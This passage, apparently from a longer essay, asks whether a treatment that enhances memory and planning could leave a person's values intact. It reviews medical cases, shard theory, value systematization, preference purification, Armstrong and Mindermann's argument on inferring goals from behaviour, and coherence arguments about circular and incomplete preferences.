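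A patient's choices alone do not show whether the drug has changed what he values or only what he does. Many patients who gamble away their savings are horrified by what they are doing, and think of the urge as the composer thinks of her craving for a cigarette. They would not accept that they now value gambling more than their family's security. Others enjoy the gambling and see no problem until the money runs out. Both kinds of patient may place exactly the same bets, so if we went only by their choices, we would have to say that they have the same values.

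Drugs can weaken urges as well as strengthen them. Semaglutide, a GLP-1 drug prescribed for diabetes and weight loss, imitates a gut hormone. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues, 2025), 48 people took low doses of the drug or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide reported less craving for alcohol and drank less on the days they drank, though they did not drink on fewer days. Because the trial assigned people at random, it is better evidence of cause than the Parkinson's survey, but it was small and short. A craving score could also fall by the same amount in someone who had wanted for years to drink less and in someone who loved wine, though the first might say that the drug let them live by their values at last and the second that it took away a pleasure they cared about.

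Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues (2004) reported on a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease, whose doctors treated him by stimulating a region deep in the brain that helps control movement. With the stimulation on, he could move well, but he became manic and ran up serious debts, and medication did not control the mania. With it off, his mind was clear, but he was so disabled that he would have to live in a nursing home. The doctors could find no setting that gave him both mobility and sound judgment. They turned the stimulation off, judged him competent to decide, and asked him what he wanted. He chose to have it on, knowing he would then have to live in a psychiatric hospital.

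While his mind was clear, he foresaw life with and without stimulation and compared the two, which is the realistic method. The hedonistic chess program would instead have scored the future by the feelings of his manic self. He reached a definite answer, even though mobility and a sound mind are about as hard to measure on one scale as any two goods. He may always have cared more about being able to move, or he may have decided only when the doctors asked. He made the choice once, so nobody can check whether he would have answered the same way on another day or if the doctors had worded the question differently.

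## How values form and where they sit in a human mind

A docter who wanted to sharpen the composer's mind without changing her values would need to know what those values are made of and which parts of her brain they depend on. Nobody knows this in any detail. Researchers interested in how artificial minds might acquire values have proposed several accounts of how humans acquire theirs, and each implies something different about what the doctor would have to leave alone. These accounts are supported more by everyday examples than by experiments.

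### Learned habits that act in context

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 that human values are "shards", learned influences on decisions that become active only in situations like those in which they were reinforced. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes how one might form. Someone tells a joke, sees a friend smile and finds the smile rewarding. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to meet the friend, so that similar thoughts come more readily in similar situations.

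A longer example, about a baby who likes juice, shows how a reflex could grow into something like a value.

1. The baby tastes juice, and the sweetness strengthens whatever she did just before. She learns to drink juice that is in front of her.
2. Another day the juice is beside her. She happens to turn, sees it and drinks. Now the reward strengthens turning round as well.
3. Later the juice is across the room. She blunders about until she is close to it, and her older habits do the rest. She learns to move towards places where there is juice.
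4. Once she can predict what her actions will lead to, the same process strengthens thoughts of juice that end in successful plans. She can now set out for juice she cannot see, or make one plan that gets her both juice and a friend's company.

On this account, her genes supply the response to sweetness and the ability to learn, but no concept of juice. Pope and Turner metaphorically describe shards as "bidding" for plans, meaning that an active shard makes the person more likely to adopt some plans and less likely to adopt others. Unlike a utility function, a shard need not rank every possible outcome.

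Turner imagines a fondness for sweets as thousands of small rules. One makes a person reach for a sweet they can see, another makes them plan to get one when they are hungry, and another makes their mouth water at the word. Deleting that last rule would leave them about as fond of sweets as before. But if somebody replaced the concept of a sweet with the concept of a flower in every rule, the person would eat flowers, even though no rule had been deleted. So to preserve a shard, a self-modifier has to keep the shard's concepts roughly intact, along with its strength and the range of situations that activate it.

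How often those situations arise also matters, and depends partly on the world outside the brain. Turner describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday house, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this about himself, he will stay away from the house and try to get rid of the tendency. If circumstances forced him to live there, he would treat her far worse even if the shards he arrived with did not change. We could say that his values had stayed the same, because his tendencies had, or that they had changed, because different tendencies now guided his everyday behaviour.

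Shards also keep changing for as long as a person learns. In Turner's example, Alice, an atheist, is dating Rick, who is religious. She finds it rewarding to please him by going to church with him, so churchgoing gradually becomes attractive in itself and she ends up converting. Turner suspects that her wish to please Rick favours the conversion from the start, but works through innocent reasons such as curiosity or respect, because her other values would block an open plan to convert. One reader objected that all her shards draw on the same picture of the world, so if one is sensitive to where churchgoing will lead, the others should be too. Turner was unsure, and suggested that some planning happens below awareness, where not every shard can affect it. A simpler version of the story needs no concealment, because each visit is attractive on its own terms and no part of Alice plans the conversion.

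Either way, a treatment that altered only what the composer finds rewarding could leave her values intact at first but change them over the following years. If she stopped enjoying evenings with her brother, she would probably seek him out less. The doctor would therefore have to protect her reward system as well as what she has already learned.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory leaves too little for genes to do. Pope and Turner assume that people learn most of their brain circuits from scratch, but behaviour geneticists, who compare twins and other relatives, find that many values are partly heritable. Genetic differences account for about 40% of the variation in political values between people in the populations studied. A 2015 analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, put average heritability at 49%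 and found that growing up in the same home usually made little difference. Miller also pointed out that the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He argued that heritability should fall with age if genes only set up a crude reward system before birth and experience did the rest.

Pope and Turner replied that their theory is about how genes influence values and does not predict low heritability. Genes can make people differ in what they find rewarding, and those differences shape what people learn throughout their lives. Pope compared this to training an artificial learner. At first it acts at random, whatever its reward, but its behaviour increasingly reflects the reward as training continues. Heritability that rises with age is therefore unsurprising. Turner added that mathematical ability is heritable, although our ancestors are unlikely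 to have been selected for doing algebra.

This reply answers the argument from heritability estimates, because those estimates do not show how genes have their effect. It is a weaker answer to Miller's broader point that biologists have explained much animal behaviour, such as mate choice, by asking what problem it evolved to solve. If human affection for siblings also depends on specialized inherited machinery, the doctor has to leave that machinery intact as well.

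Another criticism is that people don't learn only from reward. They copy one another from infancy, they believe what others tell them, and they can overrule a habit by thinking about it. Someone reaching for a carton of juice may stop when they remember that it belongs to a colleague. Many long-term aims probably come more from other people's words and example than from past rewards. An account of human values has to explain how people make such aims their own.

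### Purposes read into the past

*Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (Benson-Tilsen, 2022) suggests that people acquire many of their values by interpreting behaviour, mostly their own. A person in effect asks what a coherent agent who acted as they did would have been trying to achieve, then adopts the answer as a goal and pursues it more deliberately than before. They go on to interpret their later actions in the same way. The process can start from inborn responses such as hunger, pain and a newborn's interest in faces, none of which requires the baby to have a goal in mind.

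Suppose the composer began teaching at twenty to pay the rent, and often stayed late with pupils because the trains were infrequent. Ten years later she looks back on her lessons, concludes that she is someone who cares about teaching, and starts turning down better-paid work to do it. She now values teaching, though caring about it played no part in the early lessons.

Benson-Tilsen collects several patterns that fit this idea. People who have agreed to display a small sign are much more likely to accept a big, ugly one with a similar message later, perhaps because they infer from the first step that the cause matters to them. People who have spent a lot on a project may treat the spending as evidence that it is worthwhile. Someone who helps a stranger may come to care about them. Nobody is born with the concept of death, but children avoid pain, illness, getting lost and being alone, and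 death resembles an extreme version of all of these. People can also infer value from how others behave, as when a mother stops a small child from touching a glass sculpture and the child concludes that it is precious. The psychologist Daryl Bem had earlier proposed a similar account, called self-perception theory. The students who built an orderly set of prices on an arbitrary first answer may have been doing something like this on a small scale.

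But almost any behaviour fits many purposes, and the idea includes no rule for choosing among them. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges this, and thinks that even calling it a hypothesis may be presumptuous. For example, infants take a special interest in snakes without clearly fearing them, while perhaps 40% of adults say they are afraid of snakes. The adults may have taken their early interest as a sign that snakes are dangerous, but they could equally have concluded that snakes are good to eat. Infants also stare at faces, and they don't grow up to fear them. People also sometimes do the opposite of what the idea predicts, treating a good deed as permission for a bad one.

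Some rival explanations can be tested against this one. People who accept the big sign might only want to look consistent to their neighbours. If so, they should often drop the cause when nobody is watching, whereas people who have adopted it as a goal should carry on. Other rivals are harder to separate. People might pour money into a failing project out of a simple habit of sticking to plans, but Benson-Tilsen suggests that evolution may have produced that habit because it makes people act more like coherent agents, in which case both descriptions would be true.

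If people do form values like this, a self-modifier has to protect the goals they have already adopted, their memories of what they did, and their way of making sense of those memories. Checking the values is then risky, because the check itself can change them. Suppose a composer prepares for treatment by asking what she has really been trying to do all her life. She may find a purpose she had pursued without noticing, or she may create a new one by answering. Benson-Tilsen asks how to tell a fictitious goal from a real one that somebody has pursued tacitly and badly, but leaves the question open.

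### A friendship without a single location

Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *Ah Motiva 2*, argues that nearly everything else in the mind helps to make up a human value, so a value is not a separate item that a surgeon might one day find and avoid, as shards and adopted goals may seem to be. The main example is friendship. Part of being someone's friend is noticing them in the street more readily than one would an acquaintance. Another part is having skills that work best in the friend's company, so that using them makes one want the friend there. These parts support one another. If two friends have drifted apart, one may catch sight of the other and start to care again.

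Suppose a treatment deleted everything the composer knows about her brother, including his face, their shared jokes and the way he plays duets, and left only a warm feeling whenever he came into the room. The treatment would change her memory, attention and skills, but nothing that might show up on a scan as affection. Yet she would feel that warmth towards a stranger, and without familiar ways of being together to draw her back, the feeling might soon fade.

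Such a value therefore seems able to survive considerable local damage, because the remaining parts can rebuild what is missing. A slight change to every part at once could be more dangerous, because no unchanged part would be left to rebuild from. The composer's treatment is more like the second case, because it acts on memory and concentration generally.

*Ah Motiva 2* uses the example of liking blueberries to argue that abilities that serve a value, such as recognizing a face or playing a duet, can also be part of it. A person can like blueberries only if they know what blueberries are, and they learned that by seeing and handling them, which relied on the circuits that guide a hand to the fruit. Equally versatile hands of a different kind would have done just as well, so no particular hand matters, but something has to do the job that hands do. This is partly good news for a self-modifier.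 It suggests that the composer could replace much of her brain with parts that do the same work, provided that someone could say what work each part does.

For the man whose brain stimulator gave him a love of Johnny Cash, a current in one small region switched the taste on and off. The taste also depended on his hearing, his memory for songs and his understanding of the words. Since a change in one place can disable something that depends on many, his case doesn't show that the taste was located in that region alone. It does suggest that some parts matter far more than others, so a doctor who could not protect everything would at least know where to start.

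In *Ah Motiva 2*, Benson-Tilsen limits the claim to human values as they are now, and allows that a mind with a cleaner design might keep its values separate from its abilities. Even a human can separate the two to some extent. The composer could write down that her brother matters to her and keep the note safe. If she trusted the note later, it might make this value more definite than her scattered habits of caring ever did. Some values are also less entangled with the rest of the mind to begin with. A person who believes in parliamentary government wants a parliament to settle disputes, whatever they are about, and this wish can guide many other parts of the mind without being made up of them.

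Such a note has limits, though, because its meaning depends on what the reader knows. If the composer read it with no memory of her brother, she would still be committed to him, but most of their friendship would be gone. She might send him money every month, for example, not knowing that he hates being given things.

### Simpler values in place of old ones

People can also reorganize their values by thinking about them. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes how someone can come to treat their earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Physicists did something similar with their beliefs when they came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. A person who is upset by an oil spill, a cleared forest and a caged bear may decide that all three are harms to nature, and become an environmentalist. They will then care when a marsh is drained, which they would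 previously have ignored.

When scientists simplify their beliefs, the beliefs still have to fit the evidence. Ngo thinks that when people simplify their values, they are held back by conservatism, by which he means preserving what they already care about. Utilitarians, for whom only welfare matters in the end, give up a lot of conservatism for simplicity. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever that seemed useful. Their behaviour might look the same as before until a useful lie came along. People seem to systematize their moral views more than their other preferences, and few feel any need for a general theory of which foods they like. Their values can also become more specific, for instance if they start out caring about friendship in general and end up caring mainly about a few particular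 friends.

In the discussion of *Value systematization*, one critic asked why a mind would ever replace its values with a simpler principle. Someone who cares about three things and finds a simple principle that covers them all could, the critic argued, use it as a shortcut and check now and then that it still serves the original three. On this view, people let the principle take over only because they lose track of which aims were ends and which were means. Ngo answered that the original values are often too vague to check against. Someone with two moral rules may have no procedure for cases where the rules conflict, and a broader value supplies one. The critic replied that people do choose in such cases, even if they hesitate, so they must be weighing the rules somehow. Ngo did not think this made the rules well defined, because different lines of reasoning from the same rules lead to different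 answers. For example, many people would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of several, but would not push someone in front of it, even though they see no moral difference between using a lever and using their hands.

The disagreement is about how definite the person's old values were. The person loses something if the new principle reverses an answer those values already gave, but if they gave no answer, the principle fills a gap. Both probably happen within a single change of outlook. Perhaps the gaps lie mostly in evenly balanced cases, as the kidney experiment tentatively suggested. If so, a new utilitarian who settles a close dilemma may be filling a gap, but a new utilitarian who tells a lie they would once have found plainly wrong is giving up a value they had.

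Other commenters doubted that people who seem to have systematized their values have really changed them. One thought self-described strict utilitarians often seemed to have a somewhat confused verbal part of the mind that fights the other parts and sometimes suppresses them. Another compared the stated principle to a map, and said that the old values are still there and that a person who follows the map when it conflicts with them will probably feel bad.

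Feeling bad is weak evidence that a value survives. People who leave a strict religion can feel guilty about working on the day of rest for years after they stop thinking it wrong. It would be stronger evidence if the supposed utilitarian went back to being honest whenever they were tired or off their guard, though that could also be habit. The uncertainty matters because people might want to remove their guilt. A drug that did this would only remove a nuisance if the old value were gone, but if the value were still there, the drug might destroy most of what remained of it while making the patient feel better.

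Ngo accepts that the account is very speculative. If it is right, someone who wants to keep their values must also watch how strongly they prefer simple principles to familiar attachments. A treatment that made the composer a little more impatient with exceptions could eventually rearrange everything she cares about, through arguments she found convincing.

### Doubling memory and planning

Suppose the doctor now offers the composer a stronger treatment that doubles her memory and her ability to plan, and directly affects nothing else. Each account gives a reason to expect her values to change, or at least to lead her to different choices.

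If her values are shards, her choices depend on which shards are active when she decides. Suppose she has ten free evenings a month. She decides what to do with eight of them on the day, often after her brother has phoned, and spends half of those with him. She plans the other two evenings weeks in advance, at her desk with the score in front of her, and always gives them to music. So she sees him four times a month. After the treatment she plans eight evenings in advance and leaves only two to the day, so she sees him once, though every shard is as strong as before in the situations that activate it. If planning ahead brought him vividly to mind, she might see him more often instead. Turner has also speculated that values which draw a person towards something grow more sophisticated as planning improves, while bare prohibitions do not, and people find ways round them to serve other motives.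 She might therefore start planning years ahead to look after her brother, while her rule against letting him down came to require only that she give him plenty of notice.

Her memory is the main concern with imputed coherence, because she would have twice as much past to interpret. She may now remember the evenings she spent with her brother and forget the ones she cancelled. If she could recall them all, she might conclude that music had always mattered most to her, and start living that way. Even if she remembered the cancellations accurately, she may not have had that purpose when she made them.

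If a person's friendship is spread through her whole mind, then her memory and planning are part of what she hopes to preserve, and so is some of her forgetting. She may be close to her brother today partly because she no longer remembers exactly what he said to her at their father's funeral.

She has reasons to expect both more and less value systematization. Ngo suggests that minds with less room for information need simple values more, so a bigger memory might let her keep more special loyalties and exceptions. But better planning would let her foresee more conflicts between her values, and each conflict is an occasion to look for a principle that resolves it.

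The accounts also differ on what would happen if she disliked the result and had the treatment reversed. If the treatment had only changed which shards were active when she decided, she would go back to making up her mind on the day and would resume most of the visits. But if she had come to see herself as someone who lives for music, or had worked out a principle that made family loyalty a mere means, she could keep that conclusion after forgetting the evenings and arguments that led to it. A trial period would then be a poor safeguard, because ending the treatment would remove her new abilities but not the values she had formed while using them.

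## Whether one consistent set of preferences can be recovered from a conflicted mind

A doctor who cannot locate the composer's values in her brain might still hope to infer them from her behaviour. The composer may have a consistent set of preferences that tiredness, habit and badly worded questions obscure. If so, the doctor could reconstruct it, write it down before the treatment, and check the changed composer against it, as an engineer would check the chess robot. Economists have studied this idea extensively because they usually judge a policy by whether it gives people what they prefer, and that standard is hard to apply when people's preferences change with the wording of the question.

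In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, some students said whether they would choose a coffee mug or various sums of money. Others received the mug first and said at which of the same sums they would sell it. Both groups were choosing between going home with a mug and going home with money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that the gap looks irrational but does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. They make the same point about office workers who ordered a free snack for the following week. The workers picked unhealthy options more often if they ordered in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier. The time of ordering is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but that does not show that the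 healthy snack is the right choice.

### Recovering preferences from choices

Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized "nudges", describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. On this view, an economist should work out what someone would have chosen without these limitations. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification.

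One way to recover consistent preferences is to model the errors and subtract them. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker imagined a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to a survey about health risks conflict. They proposed estimating how much extra weight the patient gave to losses and how far the patient distorted probabilities, then recalculating the preferences with both effects removed. For the mug, removing the extra weight on losses would leave a value near $3.12. But someone who thinks that people appreciate a mug properly only once they own it would keep the $7.12. The calculation can't show which value is right, because whoever sets it up has to say beforehand which effect is the error.

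Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, are more cautious. They define improvement directly by what people choose, without positing hidden true preferences. They count one option as better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. If someone would refuse to sell a mug for $5 but would take $5 over the mug when they owned neither, the mug and the $5 are unranked. If the same person would always take $10 over the mug and always take the mug over $2, the mug ranks below $10 and above $2. Bernheim and Rangel accept that economists must "live with whatever ambiguity remains".

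They also let an economist discard some choices, such as those people make when confused or manipulated, which reduces the ambiguity. But people often disagree about which choices to discard. Suppose that on Monday the composer plans to spend Friday evening with her brother, but when Friday comes she would rather write music. Some people would discard Friday's choice as a lapse of self-control, while others would discard Monday's because she can feel the pull of the work only when she is absorbed in it. Bernheim and Rangel say of a similar case that this disagreement cannot be resolved from the pattern of choices. If the doctor keeps both choices, the two ways of spending Friday are unranked.

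The doctor would end up with a partial ranking of the choices that the composer makes the same way under all conditions, and could check that these survived the treatment. But the ranking would leave out the close trade-offs between her music and her brother, which are the ones a slight shift in her motives would affect.

### An economist inside the composer

A complete ranking requires further assumptions. Infante and colleagues argue that preference purification treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists study the errors that the shell produces, but nobody explains how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences are consistent, as economists assume they are.

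Infante and colleagues imagine a man, SuperReasoner, in a cafeteria where customers tend to choose whatever food is most prominent. He has the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer, the self-control of Gandhi and all the information ever published. Otherwise he is just like Joe, an ordinary customer who is more likely to take the cream cake if it is at the front. SuperReasoner would know what the cake would do to his health, and his self-control would help him keep to a diet if he had decided on one. But he can't use any of these abilities to work out how much he wants cake compared with fruit, so he might still want the cake more when he sees it first. Infante and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to blame such choices on faulty reasoning.

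They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell exactly the same product at different prices, customers surely want to pay less, so those who pick a more expensive tariff because the price lists are complicated have made an error. Anyone can rank these tariffs by price without asking what the customer thinks, but no similar measure exists for the value of the composer's evenings with her brother.

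Hausman replied to the criticism, and in *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they had attacked. He denies that satisfying someone's preferences is what makes their life go well. He thinks preferences are usually good evidence of what would benefit a person, and that the psychologists' findings show when that evidence is unreliable. This makes purification less mysterious, because we can correct unreliable evidence without assuming that the person has a perfect set of preferences inside. But it helps the composer less than it helps a government, because she wants to know what she cares about, and that may include finishing a symphony that does her no good.

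*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which is about how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which is about whether their attitudes fit together. If purified preferences need only be structurally rational, economists can look for a consistent set of preferences that fits the person's actual attitudes, without imagining a flawless reasoner inside them. This answers the charge of inventing an inner agent, but more than one consistent set might fit equally well, and the method would then need a way to choose between them.

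### Nothing underneath

The behavioural scientist Nick Chater thinks the search for one consistent set of preferences is misguided, because there is nothing beneath people's shifting answers to find. In his book *The Mind Is Flat*, he argues that mental depth is an illusion and that we should abandon the common-sense picture of an inner world of beliefs, motives and preferences instead of revising it. According to Blackmore and Troscianko (2018), in *Out with folk psychology, in with what?*, his argument builds on a theory of vision. People feel that they see a whole scene in detail, yet they can miss large changes to a picture, which suggests that they take in much less than they think. Chater argues that people similarly make up a motive when they need one and mistake it for something that was there all along. A World Economic Forum (2018) article reports his conclusion that no therapy,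 experiment or brain scan could recover someone's true motives, because they don't exist.

Reviewers disagreed about how much of this to accept. Blackmore and Troscianko loved the first, shorter part of the book, in which Chater argues that people are deluded about their own perceptions, emotions and decisions. In *The Mind is Flat by Nick Chater*, Beckett objected that psychology experiments give only tiny glimpses of the mind, and that Chater reads too much into them when he concludes from wording effects that people have no preferences at all. In a review of *The Mind Is Flat*, the Cambridge psychologist Bekinschtein tried to write the way Chater describes people thinking, in one unbroken stream, but did not believe he really thinks like that. He thought that his memories form his desires and that unconscious biases help make him who he is.

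Chater's argument has a gap, because an answer can be definite even if people make it up on the spot. Most people have never considered what 37 plus 58 is, but everyone who works it out correctly gets 95. The composer may never have wondered whether she would leave her desk to drive her brother to hospital, but she would say yes however the doctor phrased the question. A preference that people construct when asked is indefinite only if equally good ways of constructing it lead to different results. That seems true of the price of a mug, but probably not of whether most parents would sell their children.

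### Goals and ways of pursuing them

Economists and psychologists rely heavily on what people do and say. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how much we could learn about someone's goals if we knew everything they did. They were interested in computer systems that learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any observer.

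In their model, a person's policy, π, specifies what the person does in every situation. A reward function, R, represents the person's goals by giving every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner, p, represents all the person's skills, habits and biases, and turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function fit the person if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those goals and that way of pursuing them would behave exactly as this person does. The observer already knows the whole policy, so the observer would learn nothing more by watching the person.

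Suppose the composer has a simple policy of visiting her brother if he phones and otherwise staying at home to write music. Most people would guess that she cares about both her brother and her music, and tends to forget him when nothing reminds her. Three much odder explanations fit her behaviour just as well.

| Her goals | How she pursues them | What happens when her brother phones |
|---|---|---|
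| None, so every action scores 0 | She acts this way whatever her goals are | She visits him by reflex |
| Whatever she actually does scores 1 and anything else scores 0 | She takes the action with the highest immediate score | Visiting scores 1 and composing 0, so she visits |
| Whatever she actually does scores −1 and anything else scores 0 | She takes the action with the lowest immediate score | Visiting scores −1 and composing 0, so she visits |

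Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. Every reward function fits her behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores goals and produces the actions she took.

Whether the treatment preserves her values depends on how we explain her earlier behavior. Suppose the treatment improves her memory, and as a result she visits her brother without waiting for him to phone. If she used to forget him, the treatment has helped her act on her values. If she wanted to do exactly what she did, including staying at home when he didn't phone, the treatment has either changed her values or made her act against them. If she never had any goals, there was nothing for the treatment to preserve.

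Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Suppose the simplest pair that fits the composer takes a program of a million bits. Running its planner on its reward function gives her policy, and a few more instructions turn her policy into any of the degenerate pairs in the table. If those instructions take 500 bits, each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,500 bits. The simplest pair is then at most 500 bits shorter than any of them, so a preference for simplicity will not rule them out.

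Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a sensible explanation from its exact opposite. One explanation of her behaviour is that she loves her brother and her music but is forgetful. The opposite explanation reverses every score and has her planner pursue the reverse of whatever goals it is given, so she hates both and always works against her own goals. The two reversals cancel out, so her behaviour is the same, and describing them takes only a few extra instructions.

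Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why arbitrary numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments about what counts as a bias also differ between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person from one occasion to the next, so a full account of the composer's goals and biases would also include information about whoever made the judgments. Their proofs about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, because anyone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation had the shortest program.

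People attribute goals to one another all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. One such assumption might be that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which would rule out the composer who always defeats herself. Another might be that forgetting something is not a way of choosing against it. With enough of these assumptions, observers might be able to infer a person's goals from behaviour, but they cannot infer the assumptions themselves that way.

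This result shows that we lack the evidence to identify the composer's goals, but she may still have definite ones. The same argument applies to the chess robot, which has a definite objective even though its moves would also fit a robot that wanted to lose and was extraordinarily bad at losing. A detailed scan of the composer's brain might support some explanations over others, for example by showing that thoughts of her brother fade when nothing prompts them. But someone would still have to decide which processes in her brain count as goals and which as ways of pursuing them, and for something like curiosity there may be no right answer.

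### Repairing a circle

The preferences themselves may also be inconsistent, in which case knowing them perfectly would not remove the inconsistency. A traveller might prefer New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. As with the circle through Memphis, reversing any one of these preferences would make all three consistent.

| Preference reversed | New ranking, best first |
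|---|---|
| New York over San Francisco | San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York |
| San Francisco over Los Angeles | Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco |
| Los Angeles over New York | New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles |

Each repair ranks a different city first, and that city comes second in one of the other two rankings and last in the other. There are six ways to rank three cities. The three rankings not in the table would each reverse two of the traveller's preferences, so a rule of changing as little as possible excludes them. The three in the table tie under that rule because each reverses only one preference.

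Knowing how strong each of the traveller's preferences is might help. If they would pay $50 to go to New York instead of San Francisco, $40 to go to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles, and only $5 to go to Los Angeles instead of New York, it seems reasonable to give up the $5 preference. But such amounts can depend on what the person was asked just before, as they did for the students valuing keyboards.

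Suppose that when all three cities are available, the traveller always picks New York. By Bernheim and Rangel's definition, New York is then better than San Francisco, because the traveller never picks San Francisco when New York is available. San Francisco is better than Los Angeles for the same reason. New York and Los Angeles are unranked, since the traveller picks Los Angeles when only those two are available and New York when all three are. New York is therefore the only city with no other ranked above it, and we reached this result without overruling any choice. But if the traveller instead picks whichever city comes first on the list, every city is sometimes chosen over every other, so none of them are ranked.

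*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an example of circular preferences in which the reasons behind the circle are easy to see. You can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, so in each case you prefer less sugar for the sake of your health. But you can taste the difference between one lump and three, and you prefer the sweeter cup. You therefore prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. To break the circle, you have to decide how much sweetness to give up for your health. If you have never decided, your existing preferences may not determine which way of breaking the circle is faithful to them.

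Unlike the puzzle about the composer's goals, such a circle can therefore mean that there is no fact about which consistent ranking is really the traveller's. This is so if the three preferences are equally strong and nothing else the traveller cares about favours one way of breaking the circle.

### Whether a circle is worth repairing

Gustafsson's main argument is that circular preferences are irrational because they can cost money, much as the student's conflicting bids could have lost him points. A traveller with such preferences would swap a ticket to New York for one to Los Angeles, swap that for one to San Francisco, and then pay $10 to get the New York ticket back.

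The researcher Katja Grace has asked whether this gives an incoherent agent a reason to change. The traveller lost $10 through a series of swaps that each seemed to them an improvement. Why should they reform because of the loss, rather than welcome the loss because of the improvements? Grace also suspects that incoherence spreads. Someone who would swap an apple for $1 either way, and would also swap an apple for $2 either way, is in effect indifferent between $1 and $2. By repeating such swaps, they could come to treat all sums of money as equally good. Such a person could find as much reason to become less coherent as to become more coherent.

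Grace is right that consistency alone does not favour the money. If we include it, the traveller's circle has four steps:

1. New York with $10 less is better than San Francisco.
2. San Francisco is better than Los Angeles.
3. Los Angeles is better than New York.
4. New York is better than New York with $10 less.

Dropping the fourth preference would also break the circle, but hardly anyone would do that, because most people are far surer that they don't want to lose $10 for nothing than they are about any ranking of cities. The traveller has a reason to change because they hold some preferences more firmly than others. That also fits Grace's impression that people tend to become more coherent over time. But it is only a reason to stop circling, which the traveller could do by giving up any of the other three preferences, or by keeping them all and refusing the last swap.

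Whether someone is going in circles also depends on what they care about. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* explains that a system whose choices are circular enough cannot be maximizing any interesting utility function over where it ends up. But any behaviour maximizes some function over the whole course of events, such as one that gives a high score to exactly what happened. A traveller who loves flying may be happy to arrive back in New York with $10 less. Circles are more of a problem for someone who cares about a distant result. The composer wants to finish her symphony and wants her brother to be healthy in old age, and going in circles will stop her from getting these things.

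### Gaps in a ranking

Preferences can also fail to form a single ranking because they are incomplete, meaning that the person has not ranked some pairs of options. Incomplete preferences may contain no conflict, unlike a circle, in which every pair is ranked and the rankings conflict. A person can fill a gap without reversing any preference they had, but repairing a circle always reverses at least one.

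A gap differs from a tie in that a small improvement to one option need not settle the choice. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the two were exactly tied, adding a dollar to the egg would make it the better choice, but for many people the dollar would make no difference. Suppose the composer is choosing between a post with an orchestra in a distant city and a teaching post near her brother. She prefers neither, and an extra $100 a year from the orchestra would not change that. She does prefer the orchestra post with the extra $100 to the same post without it. No utility function fits these preferences, because the teaching post would have to get the same number as both orchestra posts, and those need different numbers.

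Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that someone with preferences like these has an incentive to fill the gaps. In their example, two people share a pizza and can each veto any swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one likes anchovies more than either and the other likes them less. One will veto swapping mushroom for anchovy and the other will veto swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so they may be stuck with mushroom. If each gave up one veto, they could swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell think a single agent with incomplete preferences is in the same position.

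Suppose 100 people share the composer's preferences. Fifty have the lower-paid orchestra post and fifty the teaching post. All the teachers will get an offer of the higher-paid orchestra post, but only 20 of the people in the orchestra post will get an offer to teach. Nobody gets more than one offer. If people move only to jobs they prefer, they will refuse every offer, and 50 will stay in each post.

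Suppose instead that they all commit in advance to accept any teaching post, and to accept the higher-paid orchestra post with a 40% chance, decided by lot. On average, 20 people will then start teaching and 20 will stop, which leaves 50 teachers, 20 people in the higher-paid orchestra post and only 30 in the lower-paid one. If the composer did not know which of the 100 she would be, committing would leave her chance of living near her brother unchanged and improve her chance of better pay. Once committed, she would also choose like someone with a utility function.

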